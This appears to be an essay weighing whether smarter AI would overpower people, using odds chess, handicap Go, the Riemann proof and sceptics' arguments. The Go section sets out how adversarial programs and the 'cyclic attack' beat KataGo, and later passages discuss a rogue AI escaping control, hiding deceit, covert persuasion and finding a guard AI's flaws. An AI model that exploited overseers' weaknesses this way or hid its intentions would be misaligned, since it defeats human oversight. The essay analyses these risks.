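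Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, played three matches against these bots. He drew the queen-odds match in bullet chess, the fastest form of the game. At knight odds in blitz, where each player has a few minutes, he lost 14–2. At rook odds, he had three minutes plus two seconds a move, and moved first in eight of the fourteen games, but still lost 9½–4½. Kaufman says Nakamura expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference.

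Ratings suggest that titotal would score far lower in a rematch against Leela Chess Zero's queen-odds bot than the 90% he scored against Stockfish. By late 2024, the Leela Chess Zero project estimated the bot's rating at between 2,000 and 2,700, depending on the speed of play. Titotal's Lichess rating for rapid games was 1,600, and the Elo formula gives him an expected score of about 9% against even the bottom of that range. This is only an estimate, since he hasn't published a rematch and ratings carry over imperfectly to odds games, but these uncertainties are unlikely to account for such a large difference.

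### Slow games and different ratings

Blitz favors engines because they need hardly any time to find good moves, while people make many more mistakes when they hurry. A tournament in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025 was a fairer test. Players had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, and prize money gave them a reason to try. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that 31 of the 38 games were at rook odds. Leela won 18 of those, drew 8 and lost 5.

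That is 22 points out of 31, or 71%. Turning the Elo formula around gives the rating gap that would produce such a score:

gap = 400 × log₁₀(0.71 / 0.29) ≈ 155

The opponents' ratings averaged 2,166 on the scale of FIDE, the International Chess Federation, so Leela's performance rating was 2,166 + 155 = 2,321. Leela thus performed at the level of a FIDE Master (FM), one title below IM, despite starting every game a rook down. It also played at blitz speed, on a home computer that ran up to 12 games at once. With only 31 games, chance alone could easily have moved the figure by 100 points in either direction. Many of the opponents were teenagers or in their early twenties, and young players are often better than their ratings suggest, so adjusting for this would raise Leela's performance rating.

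Every player who won a rook-odds game in Jerusalem had at least 97% accuracy on Lichess's measure, and some players lost with 92%. The five winners simplified into winning endgames, much as titotal had done. Leela won most of its games by keeping the position so complicated that its opponents eventually overlooked something.

The results depend heavily on the time limit. Leela Chess Zero also reports 59 blitz games at rook odds against grandmasters from the world's top 50, in which Leela's performance rating was 2,909. That is nearly 600 points higher than in Jerusalem, while the usual gap between blitz and slow chess is about 500. The blitz games alone would make a rook's head start seem worth much less than it is.

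Ratings from different organisations cause similar confusion. In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could beat another of the bots over 30 consecutive blitz games. This bot starts without its queen, and its opponent starts without one knight. Kaufman writes in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) that the bot's performance in the same games, played at three minutes plus one second a move, was about 2,582 in FIDE blitz ratings, 2,860 on Lichess and 3,036 on Chess.com.

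Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games of that challenge, so Kaufman allowed the extra second a move. Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a FIDE blitz rating above 2,700, eventually won the prize with a total score of 20–14, despite a losing record on his first day. The next best player lost 32–25, and no one else came close. Leela often played into blocked positions where opponents struggled to make progress without giving back material. People who beat it needed more than 70 moves on average and had very little time left to think by the end.

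To make the results easier to compare, the table gives the approximate FIDE rating a human would need to score 50% against the bots, based on Kaufman's estimates and the performance ratings above.

| Engine's handicap | Blitz | Slow chess |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 2,400 | no published match |
| Queen for a knight | 2,600 | no published match |
| Rook | 2,900 | 2,400 |
| Knight | higher than Nakamura's | 2,600 |

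Sanders's prediction holds up fairly well on who would win but not on how easily. He expected the loss of its queen to reduce a superhuman engine to a rating of about 1,500, but in blitz Leela still plays at roughly IM strength without one. A grandmaster rated 2,500 would score about 64% against it, not the 99.7% that a 1,500 rating implies. If slow chess lowered the bot's rating by 600 points, as it does at rook odds, the bot would play at around 1,800 and the grandmaster would win nearly every game. Sanders's estimate of 200 points per pawn was also too high for an engine trained this way. The Leela Chess Zero project found that each extra point of handicap made its bot only about 70 Elo points easier to beat.

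The people who built the bots were surprised too. "I don't think anyone imagined we would be crushing Grandmasters", Kaufman wrote after Jerusalem, referring to rapid games at rook odds. He had spent years playing and studying odds chess, and had supplied the estimate that Sanders used. The surprise came within about two years. Most of the gain came from training and tuning Leela for odds games, and little came from its general strength at ordinary chess.

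### The strongest Go player takes two stones

A match in Seoul in July 2026 gave the human more favourable conditions. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, each trying to surround more territory than the other. The weaker player can receive a head start in stones. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received two against KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program. Lantz explains in *go lives* that this amounts to White passing on its first turn. KataGo, playing White, also gave up nearly all the points White normally gets for moving second.

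Shin had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating during his turns. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes the handicap and the extra time as an attempt to give both sides a roughly equal chance. Shin lost the first game badly. He won the second by 4½ points, according to the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). The South Korean journalist 권 reported in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (2026) that Shin then won the third by 11½.

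Two stones are worth about 17 points, so KataGo won back around 12 points in the second game. Shin had opened with a long standard sequence that settled as much of the board as possible, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. titotal made trades for the same reason. According to 羊城晚报, strong players can keep such a lead only by avoiding fights as much as possible, because the program almost certainly has a follow-up ready when it starts one.

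The result is good evidence that the best human is within two stones of KataGo when he has far more time. But KataGo's training includes little practice at beating weaker players from a losing position, so it resembles titotal's Stockfish more than Leela's odds bots. A program trained for handicap games against humans might well have beaten Shin.

### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

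Other people have found a flaw in KataGo that let them beat it without any head start, and let one of them beat it after giving it nine stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. Go programs normally learn by playing against themselves. The adversary instead played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and could look up how KataGo's network would respond to any position. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

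One early adversary learned to trick KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. This worked almost every time when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers blocked the trick with a simple rule and trained again. The next adversary exploited a deeper weakness with what they call the cyclic attack. The adversary lets KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside. A human can see that the ring is in danger, but KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before it loses the ring, often just one move.

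The cyclic adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo was set to play well above the best human level. Letting KataGo search further helped, but at ten million positions a move, which would take over an hour on good home hardware, it still lost 72% of its games. Yet the adversary plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it, even though KataGo beats professionals. Elo ratings can't represent this circular pattern because they place every player on a single scale. The pattern also supports Togelius's complaint that people talk about intelligence as if it were one quantity.

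Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would let a professional beat practically anyone. The attack also works on other Go programs, including some whose code is not public.

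KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions where the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of its games against the new version, using a slightly different form of the same attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, made a more thorough attempt at defence. They first tested later versions of KataGo, which had much more practice with these positions. A new adversary still won 56% of the time, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions a move. They also ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a way to win and KataGo then trained against it. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries nearly every time, but the last adversary, which had used about a quarter as much computing power as KataGo, won 42% of its games at the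 same search setting. Finally, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, to test whether KataGo's type of network caused the weakness. The new program lost 78% of its games to a retrained adversary.

The defences did make attacks harder, and a program can learn to resist any particular attack with fairly little computing power. In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. One adversary that won 81% of its games against the final KataGo at a low search setting won only 4% when KataGo searched eight times as many positions. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually solve the problem. But none of their programs became as hard to fool as a human, and an amateur can learn to avoid the trap from a short explanation.

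Sceptics can take some comfort from this, because a superhuman system may have weaknesses that much weaker opponents can find and exploit. However, the researchers had the unusual advantage of being able to study and play a copy that never changed. KataGo had been public for years and many strong players had used it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw before. AI developers have this kind of access to their own models before release, which is a good reason to attack them as hard as possible at that stage. People facing a system that had escaped and could change its behaviour would not have it. Such flaws would also be a problem for anyone who relied on a superhuman AI to guard against a rogue one, because the rogue AI might find the guard's weaknesses first.

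An engine can also dominate people despite having weaknesses. The blog post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives an example that a beginner can understand. White has extra pieces but cannot break through Black's wall, so the game is an obvious draw, yet Stockfish rates White as clearly winning. It corrects this rating only when its search reaches the rule that ends a game after 50 moves without progress. Leela does no better on such positions. But Stockfish is rated more than 800 points above the highest-rated human in history, who would score about 1% against it by the Elo formula. The post concludes that an AI could win a struggle for control of the future while still failing at some things people find easy.

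The weaker player can steer towards the engine's flaw more easily in Go than in chess. In Go, Pelrine could set up the ring almost whenever he liked. In chess, blocked positions are rare, and strong engines usually win before one arises. A rook's head start makes such positions easier to reach. Pablo Restrepo, a forum member with a Lichess rating of about 2,080, drew three blitz games against Leela's rook-odds bot by blocking the position and moving his king back and forth. He never came close to winning, but in a conflict with AI, a draw would be a good result for humanity.

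### What carries over to the real world

The main point of titotal's post still holds. Some advantages are too large for any skill to overcome, so it is wrong to say that details don't matter because the smarter side always wins. The experiments are much less useful for estimating how large the advantage must be. In 2023, a queen's advantage seemed like plenty for an amateur, but it no longer is, at least in fast games. A safety margin based on watching a system do something it hasn't practised will probably shrink once the system has practised.

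Chess also has a built-in measure of resources that the real world lacks, so nobody knows what the equivalent of a queen would be in a conflict with an AI. titotal thinks it would have to be far more than 30% more people, since generals have often won while badly outnumbered. He also lists things missing from chess that should favour the more intelligent side, such as secrets, new technology and betrayal. Christiano worries that an AI could recruit people from the opposing side, whereas a chess player can't persuade the opponent's bishop to switch. Computer strategy games are a little closer to real conflict, and one commenter on the post pointed out that good players reliably win on the hardest settings, even though these often give the computer far more resources.

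People may also fail to notice that an AI is acting against them, whereas in every experiment here, both sides could see the whole board and knew who their opponent was. titotal's argument depends on people catching a rogue AI early. Another reader objected that detecting deceit is itself a contest of intelligence, in which a hostile AI would avoid revealing itself while it was weak. The objection is strong, but it assumes an AI that is already good at hiding. A less careful or less capable AI could still give itself away, and odds games can't show which is more likely.

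Turn-taking also protects the slower player, because Stockfish has to wait for its opponent to move however fast it calculates. Outside a game, a system that worked a thousand times faster than people could take many actions before they had responded to the first one, as Wiener feared in 1960. On the other hand, the rules of chess don't let a player cut the power to the opponent's computer, and an AI in a data centre would have no such protection.

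The human successes also depended heavily on rematches. titotal lost dozens of games before he won one at rook odds. Xiong had practised against the full queen-odds bots, and Shin used his first defeat to plan the second game. If a real loss of control were permanent, people could not learn from it this way, although they might learn a lot from smaller failures beforehand.

Finally, games differ in how much room they leave for skill. Anyone can learn to draw at tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. Chess leaves much more room, and Go probably leaves even more. A reader who replied to Sanders suggested extending this trend to the real world, where intelligence would then matter far more than it does in chess. That is a reasonable guess, but it assumes that a better planner can foresee and use the extra possibilities. If the world is chaotic enough, even a very intelligent system might be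 unable to predict far enough ahead to benefit fully from them.

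## Arguments that machine intelligence will hit limits

Many sceptics expect AI to stop well short of what the argument for existential risk requires. Some think current methods can't produce general intelligence, and others think AI will gain less and less from improving itself. A third group accepts that machines may become far more intelligent than we are, but doubts that this would give them much control over a chaotic world. Results from 2025 and 2026 have weakened some of these arguments much more than others.

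### LeCun's case against language models

A large language model (LLM) learns from enormous amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. LeCun thinks this method will never reach human-level AI by itself, however large the models become. His main complaint in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) is about action. Developers now turn language models into agents, but he argues that almost none of these agents can predict the outcome of what they do. He wants to give AI a world model, which works like this:

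current state + imagined action → predicted next state

A system with a good world model could simulate many sequences of actions and pick one that leads to its goal before doing anything.

In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that language models' method of predicting the next word works well for programming and mathematics because they involve predictable sequences, while most information about the real world is much harder to predict, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). Any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. He added that, except in mathematics and software, AI merely replays knowledge people have already accumulated, according to iNews24's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (2026).

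He also has an argument from arithmetic, which DoNews's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) took from an interview clip. A typical model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the public text on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second:

text: 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 90 terabytes

vision: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

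LeCun estimates that a young child's eyes take in about as much data as the text used to train a large language model, roughly 100 terabytes each, and concludes that text alone can never produce human-level intelligence. The conclusion doesn't follow from these figures. Much of what a child sees barely changes from one second to the next, whereas text contains knowledge that took people centuries to acquire. Children born blind also grow up able to reason well. And developers no longer rely on text alone, since the leading models also learn from images and practise on problems with checkable answers. Cars and robots are better evidence for LeCun, because they involve tasks that current AI does badly.

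LeCun's argument is about the limits of language models, and he still expects machines to reach human-level intelligence eventually. He told his audience at Brown that within five years researchers might, at the very best, be convinced that they were on a good path to it. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop world models. If it succeeds, its systems will plan using a model of the world, and Carlsmith's argument for concern is about systems of that kind. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The technical case against language models can't support that much confidence, so it has to come from his other views, such as his belief that AI will advance gradually enough for people to keep it safe.

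### Mitchell on abstraction and understanding

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, asks whether a model that gets the right answer has understood the problem. She and her colleagues use cognitive science's distinction between performance, the score on a test, and competence, the general ability the test is meant to measure.

Their experiments use puzzles in the style of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 480 fairly easy puzzles, asking for both the rule and the answer. OpenAI's o3 got 77% right when it received the grids as text, compared with 73% for people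 who saw them as pictures.

The models' rules were less impressive. One puzzle required removing the top and bottom objects, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the shapes by size, broke ties using the code numbers that stood for colours, and removed the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. Overall, even the best models found the intended rule considerably less often than people did. When the puzzles were shown as pictures, no model scored above 30%, although many of the rules were right and the models failed to carry them out.

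In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) made the test of understanding harder by having five models use each rule in five ways: write a program for it, recognise which examples followed it, invent a new example, repair a broken one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. On ordinary puzzles, the models scored between 63% and 89%. They passed all five tests on only 21% to 58% of these puzzles, and sometimes contradicted a rule they had just stated correctly. On 50 new puzzles that the team wrote by hand, they passed all five tests 1% to 8% of the time.

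Some of this drop comes from requiring a solver to pass all five tests. A solver with a 90% chance of passing each one would pass all five only 59% of the time if the results were independent. The team checked that at least one colleague could solve each new puzzle in the ordinary way, but did not measure how often people pass all five tests. Most of the models also ran at low reasoning effort, and all of them are older than the best models of December 2026. Still, scores of 1% to 8% are very low, and a person who states a rule correctly doesn't usually then contradict it.

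Whether the weakness will last is less clear. Programs had done poorly on the original ARC puzzles for years, but in the 2024 contest the best one scored about 54%, and an early version of o3 then reached 88% on a similar set.

According to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" and thinks researchers should study it with methods psychologists developed for babies and animals. This is good advice for anyone deciding what to trust AI with. But an alien intelligence may still be powerful, and a system that reaches its results by strange shortcuts may be harder to predict and control.

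### Famous proofs and freelance work

The hardest test of the claim that AI only replays human knowledge came in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's Claude models. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

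The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same result. Two comparison tools confirmed that the final theorem exactly matched experts' existing statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and several independently written programs checked the steps.

The Riemann proof came at the end of a year in which AI had solved many other mathematical problems. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, list a conjecture by Paul Erdős that AI disproved in May after 80 years, OpenAI's September proof of the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, and hundreds more solutions that the company released in October. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made fun of those who had called language models mindless repeaters of text. In *The stochastic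 parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that someone asked him at dinner the night before the announcement whether such a proof was still several years away.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called the Claude-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) points out that an exceptionally talented mathematician guided the work for months, and thinks current AI could not have done it alone. He also notes that the proof would fill 250,000 pages and that mathematicians have learned no general lessons from it so far.

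The Riemann proof did need guidance, but other proofs have needed less. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it. De Toffoli and Duede object that a real proof should give people insight, which a proof nobody can read does not. That objection may matter a great deal to mathematics, but it matters much less to the question of danger, because a machine's plan could succeed without anyone understanding it.

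The proofs weaken LeCun's position less than most, since he had exempted mathematics and software a month earlier. But that exemption is large. Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known proponent of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, expects the methods to work for "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes making AI better at making AI (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). He also says that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

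Paid work is a broader test than mathematics. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. In October 2025 the best agent did so 2.5% of the time. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It is hard to see any sign of a limit in these results.

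Even so, the best agent falls short on more than half of the projects. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from its own research, and no model met the standard it expects of employees on any task. The models tended to rely on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings, which is close to what Mitchell would predict. The index also covers only projects that freelancers can do remotely, so a high score is weak evidence of ability in robotics or driving. If current methods do have a limit, the evidence suggests that it lies in physical tasks and in judgement that is hard to grade, and it no longer seems likely to lie in reasoning that can be done at a desk.

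### Diminishing returns from self-improvement

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, disputed this in January 2018 on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy.

Felten's evidence comes from computer chess. The Elo ratings of the best programs had risen in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, although computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms had both grown exponentially. Designing machines might be similar, with exponential gains in a machine's intelligence producing only linear gains in its skill as a designer. The rate of improvement would then depend on the logarithm of intelligence:

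dI/dt = k log I

If a machine improves at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, a machine with an intelligence of a million would improve only twice as fast as one with an intelligence of a thousand. Felten states that intelligence would then grow over time T like T log T, barely faster than a straight line.

With k set to 1 and natural logarithms, the slope of T log T is log T + 1. The equation requires a slope of log(T log T), which equals log T + log log T. When T is large, log T makes up nearly all of both, so the two slopes roughly agree.

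If the rate of improvement is instead proportional to intelligence itself, the equation becomes

dI/dt = kI

A machine a thousand times more intelligent now improves a thousand times as fast, so intelligence grows like e^(kT). The table compares the two formulas with k set to 1.

| T | T log T | e^T |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23 | 22,026 |
| 20 | 60 | about 490 million |
| 100 | 461 | about 2.7 × 10⁴³ |

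Diminishing returns don't always produce such slow growth. If the rate of improvement depended on the square root of intelligence, a machine four times as intelligent would improve only twice as fast, yet its intelligence would still grow roughly as the square of time. So a sceptic has to show that returns diminish very steeply. Felten finds it "very plausible" that machine design resembles chess but grants that nobody knows, and he puts the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion.

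The chess graph is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the Elo scale is logarithmic. Each 400 points of difference in rating multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten, so a program that gained 50 points a year would have odds of 10 to 1 against its original version after eight years, and 100 to 1 after sixteen. Its progress would be linear in Elo points but exponential in odds. Felten calls Elo the natural measure of chess skill, and it may be, but nobody has a natural measure of general intelligence.

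AI could also become dangerous without an intelligence explosion. Chess engines far surpassed the best human players through steady progress. If ratings of AI's ability in strategy or weapons design rose in a similarly straight line, people would have longer to prepare than in an explosion, but machines would still surpass them.

Felten also points out that computing power improved roughly ten-billion-fold over several decades without making anyone ten billion times happier. People had to find uses for the extra power, and each doubling helped a little less with things like health. This is a good reason to expect AI's benefits to arrive slowly, but a weaker reason to expect the same of its harms, since destroying something is often easier than improving it.

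Reports from inside a laboratory are more direct evidence than chess. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). Its internal index of capability had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

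The laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different account in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains, as The News International (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. AI's help may have become more important during those weeks, or it may help a lot while the remaining problems get harder, so that progress continues at the old pace. The October report deserves more weight because it gives measurements. It fits Felten's picture, but only for now, while people are still involved in most of the work, and Good was writing about machines that no longer needed people.

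### Chaos and the limits of prediction

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that even an AI vastly more intelligent than people could not do some things. They ask how well a machine could predict the future if it had as much computing power and memory as anyone likes and were limited only by the laws of physics.

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially:

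error at time t = initial error × e^(λt)

The constant λ measures how quickly the system amplifies errors. Turning the formula around shows how long a forecast remains useful:

useful time = (1/λ) × log(largest tolerable error / initial error)

Better measurements don't help much in forecasting chaotic systems, because the length of a useful forecast grows only with the logarithm of the measurements' precision. If errors double every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten days. After about ten days, weather simulations are less accurate than the historical average for the place. No amount of intelligence removes the problem entirely, because quantum physics limits how precisely anyone can measure the world, and chaos can make even atomic-scale uncertainty matter surprisingly soon.

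Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain might protect people from manipulation. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically. If whole brains do too, in ways that affect behaviour, even a superintelligence could not always predict how a person would respond. They say this is unsettled. They also grant that machines have plenty of room to beat people at many tasks, and that a superintelligence might predict the statistics of a chaotic system better than people can.

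The mathematics of chaos is sound, but it limits prediction more than control. A sailor can't predict each gust of wind but still reaches the harbour by correcting course, and casinos make money without knowing where the roulette ball will land. Chaos would also hamper people defending themselves against an AI, so the outcome of a conflict would depend on which side could predict and react better.

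### Short-term tools against long-term planners

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman apply a similar idea to strategy. They divide goals by how far ahead a system has to plan. Winning a chess game or designing a bridge is a short-term goal, since others can judge the result on its merits. Running a country for a generation and taking over the world are long-term goals.

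They accept that someone may build an AI with long-term goals, but they think it would have no insurmountable advantage over people who have powerful short-term AI to help them with engineering, hacking and defence. Their reason is that the world becomes so unpredictable over long periods that elaborate plans are no better than simple ones. They expect an AI engineer to be far more useful than an AI chief executive.

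Barak and Edelman draw part of their evidence from cognitive tests that Swedish men took for the army. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, while chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored only about 0.85 above, despite earning three times as much. Barak and Edelman infer that raw information processing matters less for long-term decisions. But executives' scores rose with company size, from about 0.4 above average in the smallest firms. The differences between Swedish men are also tiny compared with the gap people worry about between humans and AI.

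Barak and Edelman also doubt that developers could easily train a long-term planner. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a reward, sometimes only at the end. If each action has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, 37% of attempts get through 100 steps but only 0.004% get through 1,000, so rewards come too rarely to learn from. Developers can reduce this problem by rewarding progress along the way or by starting from a model that already makes few mistakes. In 2022 reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. It has since become central to training models that reason and act. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 had been running for weeks, which is closer to a plan lasting years but still far short of it.

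Their remark that checking an answer is easier than finding it has held up much better. The Riemann proof took months to find, and volunteers certified it in a day. If people could check an AI's work this way in other fields, they could use very capable systems without trusting them. But no program can check a business strategy or a peace treaty line by line.

### Why chess is a poor model

The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes a related argument in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, his review in Understanding AI of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Lee expects AI to become very capable and agrees with the book that nobody can reliably build a model with the values they want, but he doubts that intelligence would bring enough power to kill everyone.

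Lee finds a tension in the book. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that trained AI, like an evolved animal, is too complex for anyone to predict in detail, however clever they are. Yet they guess that a superintelligence could crack the secrets of DNA in under a week and design new forms of life. Lee thinks some systems are too complex for any mind to work out by thought alone, so a superintelligence would have to run experiments, which are slow and often fail. The need for experiments is a real constraint, though its strength depends on how many a machine could run at once and how much it could learn from each.

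Lee argues that these difficulties are easy to overlook in chess. Both players see the whole board, the rules are simple enough for an engine to look many moves ahead, and the sides start with equal resources, so a small difference in skill can decide the game. A rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. Odds games, in which the stronger player starts with a handicap, show that a head start can outweigh skill, but also that training can make the head start less valuable. Lee's historical example is the atomic bomb, which Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped make possible. Political leaders, who had the money and the factories, stayed in charge. However, the scientists weren't trying to take power, so the example shows only that brilliance doesn't automatically bring power.

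Lee also points out that anyone can hold their own against a chess engine by running a copy of it and playing the copy's moves. He thinks rival laboratories will have models of similar ability, so a rogue AI would face humans advised by the second-best AI. This is probably his strongest argument, but it works only if the adviser is reliable. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that nobody knows how to guarantee that, and models trained in similar ways may fail in similar ways.

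### Forecasting and persuasion in 2026

If chaos keeps even a superintelligence from predicting far ahead, AI should stop improving at forecasting once it gets near that limit. AFP (2026) reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. No AI had won the forecasting contest before, which is open to people and machines. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points a question, a statistical tie. The gap had been about as small that spring, and 20 points a year before that.

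AI caught up with very good human forecasters in about a year and had not clearly passed them by the summer. Two seasons are too few to show whether forecasting accuracy has a limit close to the human level or AI is still improving and will pass people. A clear and growing lead for the bots over the next few contests would be strong evidence against the idea that people are already close to the limit. The questions also cover only a few months, so the results provide little evidence about plans that take years.

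One argument for limits is that people are too unpredictable for AI to manipulate. Barak and Edelman were sceptical that AI could do it, and compared the task to talking a dog out of its bone. But in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

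Chatbots were much less persuasive when they argued covertly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) describe an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot quietly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

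These results are evidence against the idea that an AI could secretly steer a whole population, and they support Heninger and Johnson's doubts about precise, long-term control over people. They give less reason to doubt that an AI could persuade people by arguing openly or by pretending to be a person with a good cause. Such an AI would need only some people to send money, run errands or ignore what it was doing, and the donation experiment suggests that it could find them.

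## Arguments that capable AI would stay under human control

Some sceptics, including LeCun, expect machines to become more intelligent than people and still aren't worried. LeCun told the Google executive James Manyika in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that even if machines become better than us at research, "we will still be their boss", much as a professor directs doctoral students who may be cleverer than the professor. He acknowledged that students eventually leave to run their own laboratories, so he needs a reason why machines wouldn't do the same.

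### Dominance and evolution

LeCun gave his best-known reason in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because our ancestors were social primates who used intelligence to win status and mates. In their view, intelligence is only a means of reaching goals. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured those that had one. AI never went through natural selection, so they concluded that it has no such instinct and can serve whatever goals people set for it.

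Zador and LeCun cite other intelligent animals as evidence for this. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight over mates. Dominance therefore seems to depend more on testosterone than on intelligence.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that intelligence itself produces ambition. Bostrom, who is much more worried, also holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. But if he is right, a very intelligent machine could also have goals that disregard people's welfare.

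AI could also acquire a drive for power indirectly, because language models learn from text written by people, who did evolve. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) quotes a statement in which LeCun calls these models "intrinsically unsafe" because they have no objectives and merely emulate the humans who wrote their training text. He isn't alarmed, because he thinks they are too limited to threaten humanity. Still, his point about evolution is less reassuring for a machine that imitates people than for one built from scratch.

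Competition between AI systems might make them selfish, since developers keep and copy the models that do well. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue that this process is closer to domestication than to natural selection, because people choose which traits to keep and can choose obedience. But they think AI could be very dangerous if it went feral, copying itself and competing without human supervision.

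### Russell's coffee robot

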